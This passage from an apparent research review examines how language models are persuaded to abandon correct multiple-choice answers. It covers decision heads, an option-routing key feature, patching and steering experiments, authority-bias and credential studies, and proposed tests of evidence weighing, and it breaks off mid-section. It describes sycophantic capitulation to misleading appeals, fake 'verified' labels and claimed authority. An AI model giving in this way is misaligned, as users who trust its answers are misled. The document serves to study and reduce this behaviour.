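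The multiple-choice example from Kamath and colleagues is closer to what Sun and colleagues found. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to choose the year the Second World War ended from 1776, 1945 and 1865. A small group of heads attended to the tokens for 1945, mainly because features for correct answers were active there. The heads had some tendency to do this in any context, but it was stronger when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues tested this explanation by suppressing the correct-answer features at 1945 and adding them to one of the other dates, and they report that the results supported it.

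Two groups, using different methods and models, found that a signal at the options determines which option a head attends to. They give the signal different names, and which name is right affects whether a persuaded model has weighed the evidence. If the signal estimates correctness, an appeal that raises Sydney's score has changed the model's assessment of Sydney, but if it only marks prominence, the score may rise because the appeal keeps mentioning Sydney. The factorisation can't distinguish between these, because either signal would enter the attention logit in the same way.

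### Pushing the score of one option

Sun and colleagues tested the option-routing feature by setting its strength directly. They edited only the keys that a decision head uses at the last token. They removed the component along the feature's direction from the keys at every position, then added it back at a set strength at a single token, the line break after a chosen option. They repeated this for all four options on every held-out prompt, with or without an appeal. In Qwen, they edited both decision heads together.

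One unit of strength was one standard deviation of the feature's value at the ends of option lines in the training prompts. The table gives results on the factual questions at a strength of eight. The last column covers only cases in which the model originally preferred a different option from the one being pushed.

| Model | Chosen option selected | Switched to it from another option |
|---|---|---|
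| Llama 3 8B | 55.7% | 41.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 75.9% | 67.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 87.7% | 83.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 89.5% | 86.0% |

An edit that had no effect would score 25% in the first column of figures, because the researchers pushed each of the four options once on every prompt and one of them was already the model's answer. The switch rate excludes that option, so it better measures how much control the feature gives.

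Sun and colleagues ran two control experiments. In the first, they repeated the procedure with random directions at right angles to the learned ones. The chosen option won in 24.9% to 25% of cases, and almost no answers switched. In the second, they changed what the head would copy from the chosen line break but left its attention weights unchanged, and no answers switched. The feature therefore attracts the head's attention to an option, while the head copies separate content, the three-dimensional identity code.

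The control with random directions is a weak test, because most directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are unrelated to any particular head. Pushing a key along *u_k* would also be expected to change a head's attention, because the researchers chose *u_k* to reproduce that attention. The change in the model's answer is more informative. In Llama, editing one head out of 1,024 and letting the rest of the model respond normally switched the answer in two fifths of the cases where it could switch.

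In the other three fifths, even this push may not have drawn enough attention to the chosen option, or other heads may have kept carrying the original answer. Kamath and colleagues saw signs of such compensation when they edited attention in a name-completion task. They had to edit between 3% and 10% of the model's heads to change its prediction, but fewer than half as many when they stopped the other heads from adjusting their attention.

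A strength of eight standard deviations is also far outside what one would expect from text. In a bell-shaped distribution, fewer than one value in 700 lies more than three standard deviations above the average. The comparison is rough, because the edit measures from zero, which may not be the feature's usual value. The edit was also artificial because it removed the feature from the other three options, so the chosen option had no competition along that direction. In a real prompt, an appeal for Sydney has to overcome Canberra's score.

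The steering experiment therefore shows that the feature can control the choice, but not that appeals move it far enough to do so. The attention patching is better evidence about real appeals because both sets of attention weights came from real prompts. However, it doesn't show that this one direction produced the change in attention. A more direct test would be to restore only the clean values of the key terms at the four options in a persuaded run. If this restored the right answer about as often as restoring the whole attention pattern does, the option-routing feature would account for most of the redirection.

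Sun and colleagues also made the models harder to persuade by training a small edit to the keys of the same heads. This result supports the idea that appeals act through the keys, but the training did not restrict the edit to the direction *u_k*.

### Appeals that come after the options

In all of these factual-question prompts, the appeal comes before the options. The account depends on that order because the vectors at the option lines can't reflect later text. If a user lists the four cities first and then argues for Sydney, those vectors and the key terms are the same as in a prompt with no appeal.

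Under the rank-one approximation, this would prevent the appeal from redirecting the head towards Sydney. The appeal could still change the query term, but that multiplies all four key terms by the same number. In the invented example, Canberra would stay first for any positive query term, while a negative one would reverse the order and put Perth first, whatever the appeal argued for. If appeals placed after the options still moved a decision head's attention to the target, they would have to do so through something the approximation leaves out.

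The same objection applies to the broader idea that models choose an answer by reading a correctness score at each option. Suppose two prompts list Melbourne, Canberra, Perth and Sydney, then one asks which is the national capital and the other asks which lies on the west coast. The vectors at the options are identical in both prompts because the question comes after them, so a head that ranks the options by one fixed score would attend to the same city both times.

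Even when the question comes first, the model can't always compute an option's score by the end of that option's line. Suppose the question is which of the listed cities lies furthest west. Melbourne is right if Sydney is the only alternative but wrong if Perth is also listed, and at the end of the Melbourne line the model has no information about which cities will follow.

Models can still answer when the options come before the question, at least if they are capable enough for the task. The chat version of Llama 3.1 70B answered 92% of a set of easy science questions correctly in this order, and 99% when the question came first. Three Llama models, each tested on a different task, did well in both orders, and in each model the heads with the largest direct effects on the right letter were almost the same in both orders. When the options came first, these heads can't have relied on correctness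 scores at the options, so the models must have another way to select an answer.

That doesn't rule out heads using such scores when they are available. A head could respond to a score at the options in one order and to a match between the question and an option's content in the other. A list of the most important heads would look the same in either case. The lists also reflect only direct effects, but a decision head in the middle of a model may act mainly through later components.

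*Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) provides further evidence on how much order matters when the relevant information is a passage of text. Ok and Lee tested 21 models with up to nine billion parameters on four sets of reading-comprehension questions. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came before the question and the options, and 54.5% when it came last, which was nearly the same as with no passage. The gap almost disappeared in an older type of model whose attention runs in both directions, so the options can draw on text that comes after them.

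Ok and Lee then intervened on the option tokens. When the passage came first, blocking all attention from the options to the passage lowered accuracy from 69.3% to 42.5%. When the passage came last, they replaced the option vectors in the middle and later layers with those from the passage-first prompt, which raised accuracy by 6 points, about 40% of the gap between the two orders. Listing the options a second time, after the passage, raised it by 8.2 points. Models of this size evidently depend a good deal on option vectors that already reflect the relevant text.

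Appeals that come last may lose less of their effect than this comparison suggests. The gap was 21 to 25 points for passages of roughly 200 to 300 tokens but only 6 to 7 points for those of about 70, and many appeals are short. Following an appeal is also simpler than answering a comprehension question. To follow an appeal for Sydney, the model only has to find the option that contains the name, and the last token can take that name from the appeal and match it to the list.

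A change on the query side can divert heads that select answers. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe preliminary experiments in which this happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku while the feature for correct answers mostly stays with the right option.

The most direct way to settle the question is to rerun the FARM questions with the same appeals placed after the options, alongside clean prompts with neutral text of the same length there. If the models rarely switched answers, that would support the view that appeals work mainly by marking the options. If they switched about as often as before, the next step would be to check the decision heads' attention. A shift in attention to the target despite unchanged key terms would mean that the heads respond to more than one direction. If the answer changed while attention stayed on the right option, that would mean appeals can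 bypass these heads.

Two further conditions would make the result easier to interpret. Researchers could leave the appeal in its original place, block the option tokens from attending to it, and see whether it still works. The blocking may itself do damage, since the same kind of blocking took Ok and Lee's models 12 points below their accuracy with the passage last. Researchers could also put the appeal last and repeat the options after it, which requires no change to the model's internals. If an appeal works by marking the options, the second list should make the models easier to persuade again.

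## Which words in an appeal redirect the heads

An appeal redirects a decision head by changing the vectors at the option lines before that head acts. Sun and colleagues attribute this change to earlier heads that pick up "persuasive keywords" from the appeal, such as the name of the persuasion target. To test the role of the name, they replaced it with a generic phrase like "a person" in one experiment and with a description that still identified the target in another.

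### Taking the name out

One appeal argues for Christopher Columbus on a question whose right answer is Ferdinand Magellan. It calls Columbus a skilled navigator and cites his journals. Sun and colleagues changed "Christopher Columbus" to "a person" and kept the rest of the prompt the same, including the pronouns, the question and the four options. Llama 3 8B then chose Magellan.

The researchers used Llama 3 70B, a larger Meta model, to generate candidate generic phrases. For each appeal, they tried the valid candidates in turn on the model under study and kept the first that let it answer correctly. They started with the same 1,179 pairs per model used in the search for decision heads, and the number with an acceptable generic version ranged from 806 for OLMo to 926 for Gemma. They then dropped appeals that had not worked in their original wording or had ended in a near-tie, which left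 188 pairs for Llama, 107 for Gemma, 294 for OLMo and 279 for Qwen.

This selection guarantees the return to the right answer, so that return isn't a finding. It also excludes cases in which the rest of the appeal misled the model without the name, so the experiment may overstate how much depends on names. Valid proposals existed but none brought back the right answer in 30 cases for Gemma, 41 for Qwen, 55 for Llama and 150 for OLMo. If every one of these appeals had worked in its original wording, they would make up at most 13% (Qwen) to 34% (OLMo) of the successful appeals with a valid generic version. However, a single generic version chosen in advance would probably have failed more often to bring back the right answer, because the researchers could try several.

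Replacing the target's name with a generic phrase removes both the keyword and the argument's support for that target. The claim that "a person" was a skilled navigator gives no reason to prefer Columbus to Magellan, so a model that weighed the argument properly should also stop choosing Columbus. Comparing appeals with and without the name can show how information about the target's identity reaches the answer, but not whether the model uses that information as a keyword or as part of an argument.

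### From the appeal to the option lines

Both versions list the same options, so Sun and colleagues could swap activity between the versions on those lines even when the two appeals differed in length. They patched the attention output of one layer at a time, at every token in the list of options.

Sun and colleagues patched in both directions. Suppose a model answers Sydney when the appeal names Sydney, but Canberra when the appeal only mentions "a city". Patching from the named version into the generic one may change the answer to Sydney, and patching the other way may change it to Canberra. They call the first direction "recovery" and the second "corruption", even though recovery makes the answer wrong.

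Layers well before the decision heads generally had the strongest effects, and the layers just before them had less. An earlier version of the experiment gives a more exact location for Llama, whose decision head is in layer 17. The researchers masked the keywords with padding tokens, which normally just fill empty space, and patched blocks of adjacent layers. Patching layers 8 to 12 had the largest effect in both directions, and shortening that block by one layer at either end weakened the effect markedly. The generic phrases are a better control than padding, because models don't normally see runs of padding in the middle of a sentence.

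Sun and colleagues also checked whether heads in these layers are able to write along *u_k*, the direction of the option-routing feature. They calculated

$$\text{score} = \frac{\lVert u_k^\top B\rVert}{\lVert B\rVert_F}$$

Here *B* is a matrix that combines an earlier head's output-value circuit with an estimate of how the layers in between transform its output. The squared score is the share of the matrix's squared size that lies along *u_k*. High scores were generally concentrated in the same broad range of layers as the strong patching effects. The researchers estimated the effect of the layers in between from ordinary Wikipedia text, and the score doesn't use any head's activity on an appeal. It therefore measures how well suited a head is to changing the feature, but not how much an appeal makes it do so.

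### Freezing and replaying attention

A patch at the option lines could change the answer without going through the decision heads, so Sun and colleagues used two tests to measure how much of the effect depends on where those heads attend.

In the replay test, the researchers applied the earlier patch and recorded the decision head's resulting attention weights. They then imposed those weights on a fresh run without the patch. If the model in the example above switches from Canberra to Sydney in the fresh run, the shift in attention is enough by itself to change the answer.

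The freezing test kept the earlier patch but held the decision head's attention weights at their values from the unpatched run. Any remaining change in the answer cannot come from a shift in that head's attention. It could come through other heads, or the decision head could attend to the same places and copy altered content from them.

Sun and colleagues ran both tests in both directions and found that the decision heads' attention accounts for a substantial part of the effect. The auxiliary heads they picked in Llama, Gemma and OLMo generally accounted for less on their own. Adding them to the decision heads usually increased the share of the effect explained, by amounts that varied with the model and the test.

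The earlier attention patching compared a prompt containing an appeal with one that had none. Here both prompts contain an argument, followed by the user's claim to be sure that the model will agree. Since the user's confidence is the same in both, the shift in attention must depend on the part of the appeal about the target's identity.

### The earlier heads and what they attend to

Sun and colleagues individually tested every head in the layers before the decision heads, again by patching its output at the option lines. A head qualified if at least 10% of its attention from the options went to the appeal and if patching it moved the correct letter's probability at least one percentage point towards its value in the source run. They ranked the qualifying heads by the product of these two quantities and selected the highest-ranked ones.

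They then patched all eight selected heads at once in each model. The table shows the change in the correct letter's probability, both in percentage points and as a share of the gap between the two versions.

| Model | Named into generic: fall | Share of gap | Generic into named: rise | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 60.2 | 72% | 37.8 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 11.6 | 12% | 60.4 | 63% |
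| OLMo 2 7B | 34.0 | 66% | 28.2 | 55% |
| Qwen3 4B | 31.6 | 32% | 25.5 | 26% |

Eight heads out of several hundred or more account for much of the difference in Llama and OLMo. Qwen's shares are low partly because they are measured in probabilities. In logits, the patches moved the gap between the correct letter and the target's letter by 15.6 in one direction and 10.2 in the other, more than in Llama.

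In Gemma, replacing these heads' activity in the named version with their activity from the generic version undid most of the appeal's effect. Putting their activity from the named version into the generic one had little effect. This difference also appears in the logits. The heads may depend on information from other components.

The patches also transferred information from outside the appeal. They replaced each head's whole output, and these heads attend to the options, the instructions and the formatting of the conversation as well as the appeal.

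Sun and colleagues measured where the selected heads attend from the text of the target's option, such as the word "Sydney" after the letter D. On average, 39.7% of this attention went to the appeal. The target's name received 28.6% of the attention to the appeal, although it made up only 5.5% of the appeal's tokens. Averaged over individual cases, a token in the name received about six times its proportional share. But other words in the appeal received 52.7%, and punctuation received the rest.

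Names were less prominent when the researchers measured attention from the ends of the option lines, where the decision heads mostly attend. Only 22.2% of that attention went to the appeal, and of that share, 11.2% fell on names and 38.9% on punctuation. The information may move first from the name in the appeal to the same name in the option, and then to the end of that line. The patches can't confirm this because they covered all the tokens of each option together.

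Attention to a word is weak evidence that the word itself affects the answer. Earlier layers may already have moved information about "Sydney" to the comma after it or to a later word in the appeal, so attention to other words could be picking up either the argument or information about the name. Blocking attention from the options to the name, and separately to everything else in the appeal, would help distinguish these two possibilities.

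*Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) infers too much from a similar measurement. In the final layer of Qwen2.5 7B, each token in the conclusion of a persuasive passage received 0.63% of the attention on average, compared with 0.03% for each token in the explanation. The study concludes that confident language guides the model more than logical evaluation does. But if a conclusion follows its explanation, the vectors at the conclusion may already contain information from the explanation, so a model that had processed the reasoning could show the same pattern.

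### Replacing the name with a description

The generic phrases can't show whether an appeal needs the target's name or only wording that makes clear which option it supports. To test this, Sun and colleagues replaced the names with descriptions, such as "the Father of History" for "Herodotus". Llama 3 70B wrote almost all of the descriptions, and the researchers completed ten appeals by hand. They checked that the target's name was gone, that no description named another option and that no appeal contained an instruction to choose a particular letter.

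They covered all 4,401 appeals, 26 of which needed no change. They did not use the four models' answers to decide which descriptions to keep, so the success rate of these appeals is itself a result. The rates below are for questions that each model answered correctly on the clean prompt.

| Model | Any wrong answer: name | Any wrong answer: description | Persuasion target: name | Persuasion target: description |
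|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 46.7% | 33.6% | 42.5% | 30.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 34.0% | 21.5% | 30.2% | 16.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 63.4% | 39.2% | 54.6% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 53.9% | 26.7% | 53.0% | 21.0% |

The appeals still produced many switches to the target, but the rate fell in every model, to 72% of its original level in Llama, about 55% in Gemma and OLMo, and 40% in Qwen. Matching the name in the appeal to the name in the option can't explain the remaining switches.

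General confusion is also an unlikely explanation. Every model chose the target more than five times as often as the average of the other two wrong options. Some of that lead might exist without an appeal, because GPT-4 had selected the target as the most suitable wrong answer.

The drop in success is only a rough measure of how much literal matching contributes. A model has to connect "the Father of History" with Herodotus before the appeal can favour him, and small models may sometimes fail. In Qwen, the smallest of the four, wrong answers other than the target rose from 0.9% to 5.7%, perhaps because it matched some descriptions to a different option. A description may also strengthen an appeal, since "the Father of History" sounds more authoritative than a bare name.

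Sun and colleagues then repeated their search over all heads, using description-only appeals that had worked. In every model, the same decision heads ranked highest as before, though Qwen's two swapped ranks. Patching one of them raised the probability of the correct letter by 55 percentage points in Llama, 72 in Gemma, 39 in OLMo and about 34 or 35 in Qwen. These increases are close to those for the original appeals, although the sets of successful appeals differ.

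This search patched heads only at the last token, so it doesn't show whether the earlier heads that respond to names also respond to descriptions. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* that mostly the same early heads carry a user's opinion whether the user gives an option's letter or only describes the option.

Naming the target helps an appeal but isn't necessary, so "keyword reading" is too narrow an explanation if it means matching identical words. In a broader version, the model could connect the description with Herodotus and then favour that option only because the appeal has brought him up, whatever it argues.

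Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found that language models give higher logits to tokens that have already appeared in the prompt, even random ones, and that meaning influences the size of the effect. In the persuasion experiments, the model answers with a letter, so a higher logit for "Sydney" would not directly raise the logit for D. Mentioning Sydney would have to affect the answer by making its option line more likely to attract attention.

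Neither rewording shows whether models respond to the mention of an option or to the argument for it, because the original appeals all argue for the option they name. A passage that mentions Sydney just as often but argues that it is not the capital would help separate the two. If models chose Sydney more often after reading it, mention alone could explain much of the effect. If they chose it less often, they would have to be using what the passage claims about Sydney.

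## Whether the same heads respond to good evidence

In the abstract of the first version of their paper, published in May 2026, Sun and colleagues describe the decision heads as "not reasoning over evidence". That is a fair description of the heads, which copy whichever option they attend to, but the experiments on copying don't show that it applies to the whole model.

The narrowest of three claims is that the decision heads copy. A stronger claim is that the signal directing their attention depends on something like the mention of a name, not on the quality of the evidence. The strongest is that the model as a whole does not weigh evidence, so a good argument and a bad one for the same option would change its answer by the same amount. Showing that the heads copy doesn't settle either of the stronger claims, because earlier layers could weigh the evidence before the heads act.

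A copying head could even belong to a model that weighs evidence perfectly. Suppose the earlier layers combined the question, the appeal and the model's stored knowledge into a probability *P_j* for each option, and wrote its logarithm at the end of that option's line. If a decision head's attention logit were this number times a constant *β*, the softmax would give

$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(\beta \log P_j)}{\sum_k \exp(\beta \log P_k)} = \frac{P_j^{\beta}}{\sum_k P_k^{\beta}}$$

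With *β* = 1, the head would divide its attention among the options in proportion to their probabilities. A larger *β* would concentrate it on the most probable one. If the earlier layers of a second model instead encoded only how often the appeal mentions each option, its decision head could still have the same weights as the first model's. The head would copy in both models, and restoring its clean attention weights after a successful appeal could bring back the right answer in both.

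Patching a single decision head recovers only part of the probability lost to an appeal, so the model might weigh evidence through another mechanism even if the signal didn't depend on the quality of the evidence.

### How the wording changed

The first version calls the signal that directs the heads an "evidence-routing feature" in the abstract, but an option-routing feature in most of the main text. The second name fits the experiments better, because they show that the signal can select an option, but not that it represents evidence. The first version also says that the option with the largest key term entirely determines the model's choice.

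In the appendices of the revised version, Sun and colleagues are more careful, saying only that the feature helps determine where the head attends. They also added an experiment in which the model ought to change its answer, and concluded that the decision heads have a broader role in "context-dependent option selection that persuasion can exploit".

### When changing the answer is right

This experiment used BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA, in which each question comes with a short and a longer context. In an invented example of the same kind, the short context is "Anna and Ben were both at the meeting" and the question is "Who handed in the report late?" The options are Anna, Ben and "cannot be determined", and the last is correct. The longer context adds that Ben finished his report two days after the deadline and Anna finished hers a week before it, so the correct answer becomes Ben. A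 system message instructs the model to use only the stated context and to choose the "unknown" option when the evidence is insufficient.

Sun and colleagues screened pairs until they had 500 for each model on which it answered both versions correctly, choosing "cannot be determined" without the evidence and the right person with it. Gemma needed 581 pairs to reach that number, Qwen 633, Llama 727 and OLMo 1,776. Gemma was therefore correct on 86% of the pairs it saw, which suggests that it takes account of what a text establishes, while OLMo was correct on only 28%.

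The researchers then patched every head, one at a time, from the longer prompt into the shorter one, again at the last token. This tests whether one head's output is enough to produce the same change as the evidence. The table shows how much patching raised the right person's probability, in percentage points, and the right person's logit relative to the "unknown" option's. The last column gives the share of the 500 answers that switched to the right person.

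| Model and head | Rank among all heads | Rise in probability | Rise in relative logit | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, L17H24 | 1 | 41.0 | 4.64 | 44.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B, L29H11 | 1 | 47.3 | 11.03 | 47.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B, L18H18 | 1 | 44.1 | 4.40 | 61.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B, L18H19 | 2 | 30.5 | 3.05 | 40.4% |
| Qwen3 4B, L24H29 | 1 | 6.3 | 11.29 | 6.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, L24H31 | 3 | 1.9 | 8.72 | 1.4% |

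All of these except OLMo's L18H18 are decision heads from the persuasion experiments, and L18H18 ranked second there. Qwen's heads rank high, but patching them rarely switches the answer. On the short prompts, "cannot be determined" led in Qwen by an average of 22.8 logits. Patching L24H29 cut that lead to 11.5, the largest effect in the table in logits, but the right person's probability was still close to zero. The researchers patched Qwen's two heads separately here. Their effects add up to 20.0 logits, slightly less than the average gap, though patching them together could have a larger or smaller effect than the sum.

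The chance that the head ranked first for false appeals would also rank first for good evidence by luck is about one in a thousand, so the decision heads are very unlikely to be specific to persuasion. They seem to belong to a general mechanism for selecting an option based on the context, and a false appeal works by giving that mechanism misleading input.

How the mechanism treats evidence is less clear. In the example above, the added text names Anna and Ben once each, so the model can't pick Ben by counting mentions and has to use what the text says about each of them. That counts against the crudest version of the keyword account, at least for questions built this way. However, a shallow association between "Ben" and "after the deadline" might be enough to pick Ben. The evidence in BBQ is also either absent or decisive, and the model doesn't have to balance it against anything it learned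 in training.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether OLMo's L18H18 acts through its attention. Restoring only how the head divided its attention among the listed options reproduced 59% of the effect of patching its whole output. The figure for L18H19 on appeals that don't name their target was 80%, so redirected attention explains less of L18H18's effect.

*Ablation-Reversible Heads Don't Transfer* (Quirke, 2026) gives another reason for caution about assigning roles to heads. It studied three models with seven to eight billion parameters, looking at heads that a behaviour depends on, that encode it in a simple form, and that bring it back when restored after ablation. These heads routinely failed to carry the computation into a different prompt. The BBQ patches moved activity only between two versions of one question, with the same options in the same order, so they could succeed even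 if the head transmitted only a letter or a position.

A different method also finds that good and bad updates share components. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, looked for individual weights in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B that support giving in to a user's unsupported claim or doubt. They collected 512 examples per model in which it gave in, and scored each weight *w* by

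$$-w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}$$

Here *ℓ* is the loss on the model's mistaken answer, which grows as that answer becomes less likely. The score estimates how much the loss would rise if the weight were set to zero. The researchers excluded the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring of the others to zero, about one in ten million of those eligible.

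The pruned models gave in less often, including on questions from another dataset, and did about as well as before on unrelated tasks. But they also became less likely to correct a wrong answer when an expert, a reference work or a tool result pointed to the right one, even though no examples of that kind were used to choose the weights. When Shapira and colleagues repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same, compared with 70% to 85% when the original selection was repeated with fresh examples. Giving in and accepting good evidence therefore depend on some of the same weights, but probably not all of them.

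### What weighing would look like

If a model weighs evidence, its response should grow with the strength of the evidence while the target and the number of mentions stay fixed. Bayes' rule gives a standard for this when the reliability of a source is known. Suppose a source picks the right one of four options with probability *p*, and its mistakes fall evenly on the other three. If it says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, the odds should change as follows:

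$$\frac{P(\text{Sydney}\mid\text{claim})}{P(\text{Canberra}\mid\text{claim})} = \frac{P(\text{Sydney})}{P(\text{Canberra})}\times\frac{3p}{1-p}$$

The table applies this to an invented model that starts with 95% on Canberra, 2% on Sydney and 1.5% on each of the others.

| Accuracy of the source | Factor applied to the odds | Probability of Sydney afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.7% |
| 25% | 1 | 2.0% |
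| 50% | 3 | 5.8% |
| 90% | 27 | 35.5% |
| 99% | 297 | 85.8% |

This model should switch to Sydney only if the source is right more than about 94% of the time. A source with 25% accuracy is no better than guessing, and one with 10% accuracy should make Sydney less likely. A model that responded only to the mention of Sydney would move toward Sydney by the same amount in every row.

Shapira and colleagues ran a behavioural test close to this one on four commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took exam questions that each model answered correctly and added a claim for the wrong option that another model, Llama 3.3 70B, ranked as most plausible. They kept the claim and the wrong option the same and varied the prompt's figure for how often the source had been right before. The models adopted the wrong answer more often as the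 stated accuracy rose.

The models followed a wrong claim in this experiment, but that doesn't make the update unreasonable. Shapira and colleagues argue for judging an update by the support available when the model answers, because the model can't see the answer key. It may be sensible to follow a source with a long record of accuracy even on a question it gets wrong.

In another test, the user and an outside source each endorsed a different wrong option in the same prompt. When the models changed their answer, they more often sided with whichever of the two the prompt presented as more trustworthy. This preference can't come from an option merely being mentioned, since both were, or from one option being more plausible, since the researchers also swapped which option each endorsed.

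A model can update in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Comparing its update with Bayes' rule requires knowing how confident it was beforehand and how informative it should take the source to be. Shapira and colleagues use the rule only as an ideal for judging updates, and they cite earlier work in which models' responses often departed from Bayesian benchmarks.

Models also differ in how readily they change their answers. Shapira and colleagues compared suggestions from users with suggestions from sources described as trustworthy. In half of the cases, the model had started with a wrong answer and the suggestion was correct. Opus 5 adopted 21% of the suggestions from users and 27% of those from the sources, while Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Opus 5 barely distinguished between a user's belief and a credible correction, although it looks much less gullible than Sonnet 5 if one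 counts only how often each gave in to users. Its stronger initial confidence may be part of the reason.

### Credentials and labels

Most real texts convey a source's credibility by describing the source, not by stating its accuracy rate. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) added short notes suggesting a wrong answer to trivia questions. They kept the wrong answer the same and varied how authoritative the note sounded. In all five open models tested this way, a hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers and an attribution to a "verified source" changed the most. The two wordings of intermediate authority did not always rank in the expected order. With the verified label, the note overturned between 45% and 88% of correct answers in seven of eight models, including commercial ones.

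The effects come in the order we would expect if the models were weighing evidence, since a verified claim deserves more trust than a hedged one. But anyone can call a claim "verified", and the prompt gave no sign that this one had been checked. The models may have learned that such words usually accompany reliable information, without assessing whether they do in a particular case. They would then be responding to apparent quality, which is more than counting names but less than examining the evidence.

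Kumar and Chopra also found that models register who is making the claim. They fitted one direction in the residual stream to endorsements from sources and another to endorsements from users, then removed each in turn:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat{v})\,\hat{v}$$

Here *h* is the vector at a position and *v̂* is the direction, scaled to length one. In Qwen3.5 27B, removing the source direction lowered agreement with wrong sources by 70 percentage points and with wrong users by 17. Removing the user direction lowered agreement with wrong sources by 11 points and with wrong users by 42. In two other models, removing a direction also had a larger effect on agreement with the matching cue. So an early stage can carry information about the origin of a claim, even if a later head only copies an option. This separation is compatible with the shared weights that Shapira and colleagues found, because both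 overlaps are partial.

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, varied professional rank in medical exam questions. After the answer options, the prompt said that a first-year medical student, third-year student, chief resident or board-certified physician thought a particular wrong option was correct. In all three models tested, each step up in rank lowered accuracy further. With the physician's hint, accuracy fell to 15% in Llama 3.1 8B, 29% in Qwen3 8B and 34% in Gemma 2 9B. Joswin and colleagues compare these figures with a baseline of about 60%, but they also say they used only questions the models had answered correctly without a hint, which would make the baseline 100%. The ordering by rank is the same with either baseline.

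Joswin and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output matrix to the vectors of earlier layers, to find where the hint took effect. With the physician's hint, the suggested letter scored above the correct one from layer 17 onward in Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3 8B, an earlier model of the same size, also has its decision head in layer 17. This may be a coincidence, since Joswin and colleagues did not patch individual heads and may number layers differently. If the same head is involved, the hint can't have influenced it by marking the option lines, because those come before the hint. The hint would have to act on the head's query or through the letter it names.

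Joswin and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of rank. For each question, they subtracted the last token's vector with no hint from its vector with the physician's hint, then added the difference to a run without a hint. This switched between 63% and 82% of the answers to the suggested letter. Averaging the differences over all questions and adding that average instead switched no more than 7%. They infer that authority has no general "trust more" direction. But hints on different questions name different letters, so averaging probably cancels the information about which letter to choose. A general signal for authority could still exist earlier in the model, before it combines with a letter, as Kumar and Chopra's results suggest.

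Some descriptions of expertise have little effect. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed on average 63.7% of the time with wrong opinions that users stated without support or credentials. In a separate comparison, describing the user as a beginner, intermediate or advanced in the subject changed the rate of agreement by at most 4.4% in any one model. Calling oneself advanced is a vaguer credential than a medical licence, and the study used different models and put the credential before the question. Any of these differences could explain why "advanced" had so little effect when "board-certified" had a strong one. Either way, a model that responds so differently to the two does not weigh credentials uniformly.

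### Varying the argument itself

The quality of evidence depends on the argument itself as well as the reliability of its source, since an argument can be good or bad whoever makes it. No mechanistic study yet appears to have varied the quality of the argument while keeping the answer it argues for the same.

*Expert Heads*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, reports that a small set of heads in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models consistently favoured the documents relevant to a task, wherever they appeared in the prompt. Good evidence must be relevant, but a relevant document can still be unreliable or poorly argued.

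The decision heads can use the strength of evidence only if the model represents it somewhere earlier. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, looked for such a signal in 22 open models with between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters. He used about 20,600 short medical claims, each graded for how well research supports it, and trained probes to predict the grade from the vector at the end of the claim. The median score was 71.8, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. When he asked the models to state the grade, they did no better than chance.

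The signal came largely from the wording of the claims, and it did not transfer to other medical topics or grading systems. The probes therefore offer little support for a general representation of evidential strength. They also don't rule one out for arguments in a prompt, because the claims were presented without the studies behind them. A model had to connect a claim such as "this treatment helps these patients" with whatever it had learned about the research, which is a different task from judging an argument it has just been given.

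A direct test could use several passages that argue for the same option, all of the same length and mentioning the option equally often. If the question is Australia's capital and the option is Sydney, one passage could cite the city's opera house, another its size, and a third a clause in the constitution naming it as the seat of government. The opera house is irrelevant, size is weak evidence, and the clause would be decisive if it existed. People who don't know the answer could rate the passages, so that the ranking would not depend on the researchers' views. A model may reject the constitutional claim because it has learned that Canberra is the capital, so the experiment should also include invented countries, for which it has learned no capital.

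The researcher would then measure the answer, the decision head's attention and the key term at the target's option line. The table shows what two simple accounts of the key term predict.

| Change to the passage | If the key term reflects mentions | If it reflects evidential strength |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger reason, same mentions | No change | Rises |
| Same reason repeated, with more mentions | Rises | Little or no change |
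| Argument against the target, same mentions | No change | Falls |
| Stated accuracy of the source raised | No change | Rises |

Patching would show whether any change in the key term affects the answer. If inserting the key term from the strong passage into the run with the weak one moved the answer towards Sydney, the copying heads would be passing on the result of an earlier assessment. If the key term did not vary with the strength of the argument but the answer did, the model would be weighing evidence through other components. There would be a case for saying that the model ignored the quality of the arguments only if neither the key term nor the answer varied.

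## When a user states a wrong opinion or asks "Are you sure?"

A user can also make a model give up a correct answer without offering an argument. "I believe the answer is B" names an option but gives no reason for it, and "Are you sure?" names no option. Chen and colleagues studied both in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B as forms of sycophantic agreement, in which a model abandons a correct answer to match what the user says or seems to want. A bare opinion is a simpler case than an appeal because the model has nothing to weigh except the fact that the user holds it.

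### Three versions of one question

Chen and colleagues started with 2,476 four-option questions from the science, medicine and engineering subjects of MMLU, leaving out subjects such as mathematics, where the model has to calculate. Each prompt ended with the opening of the model's reply, "I believe the answer is (", so that the next token would be a letter.

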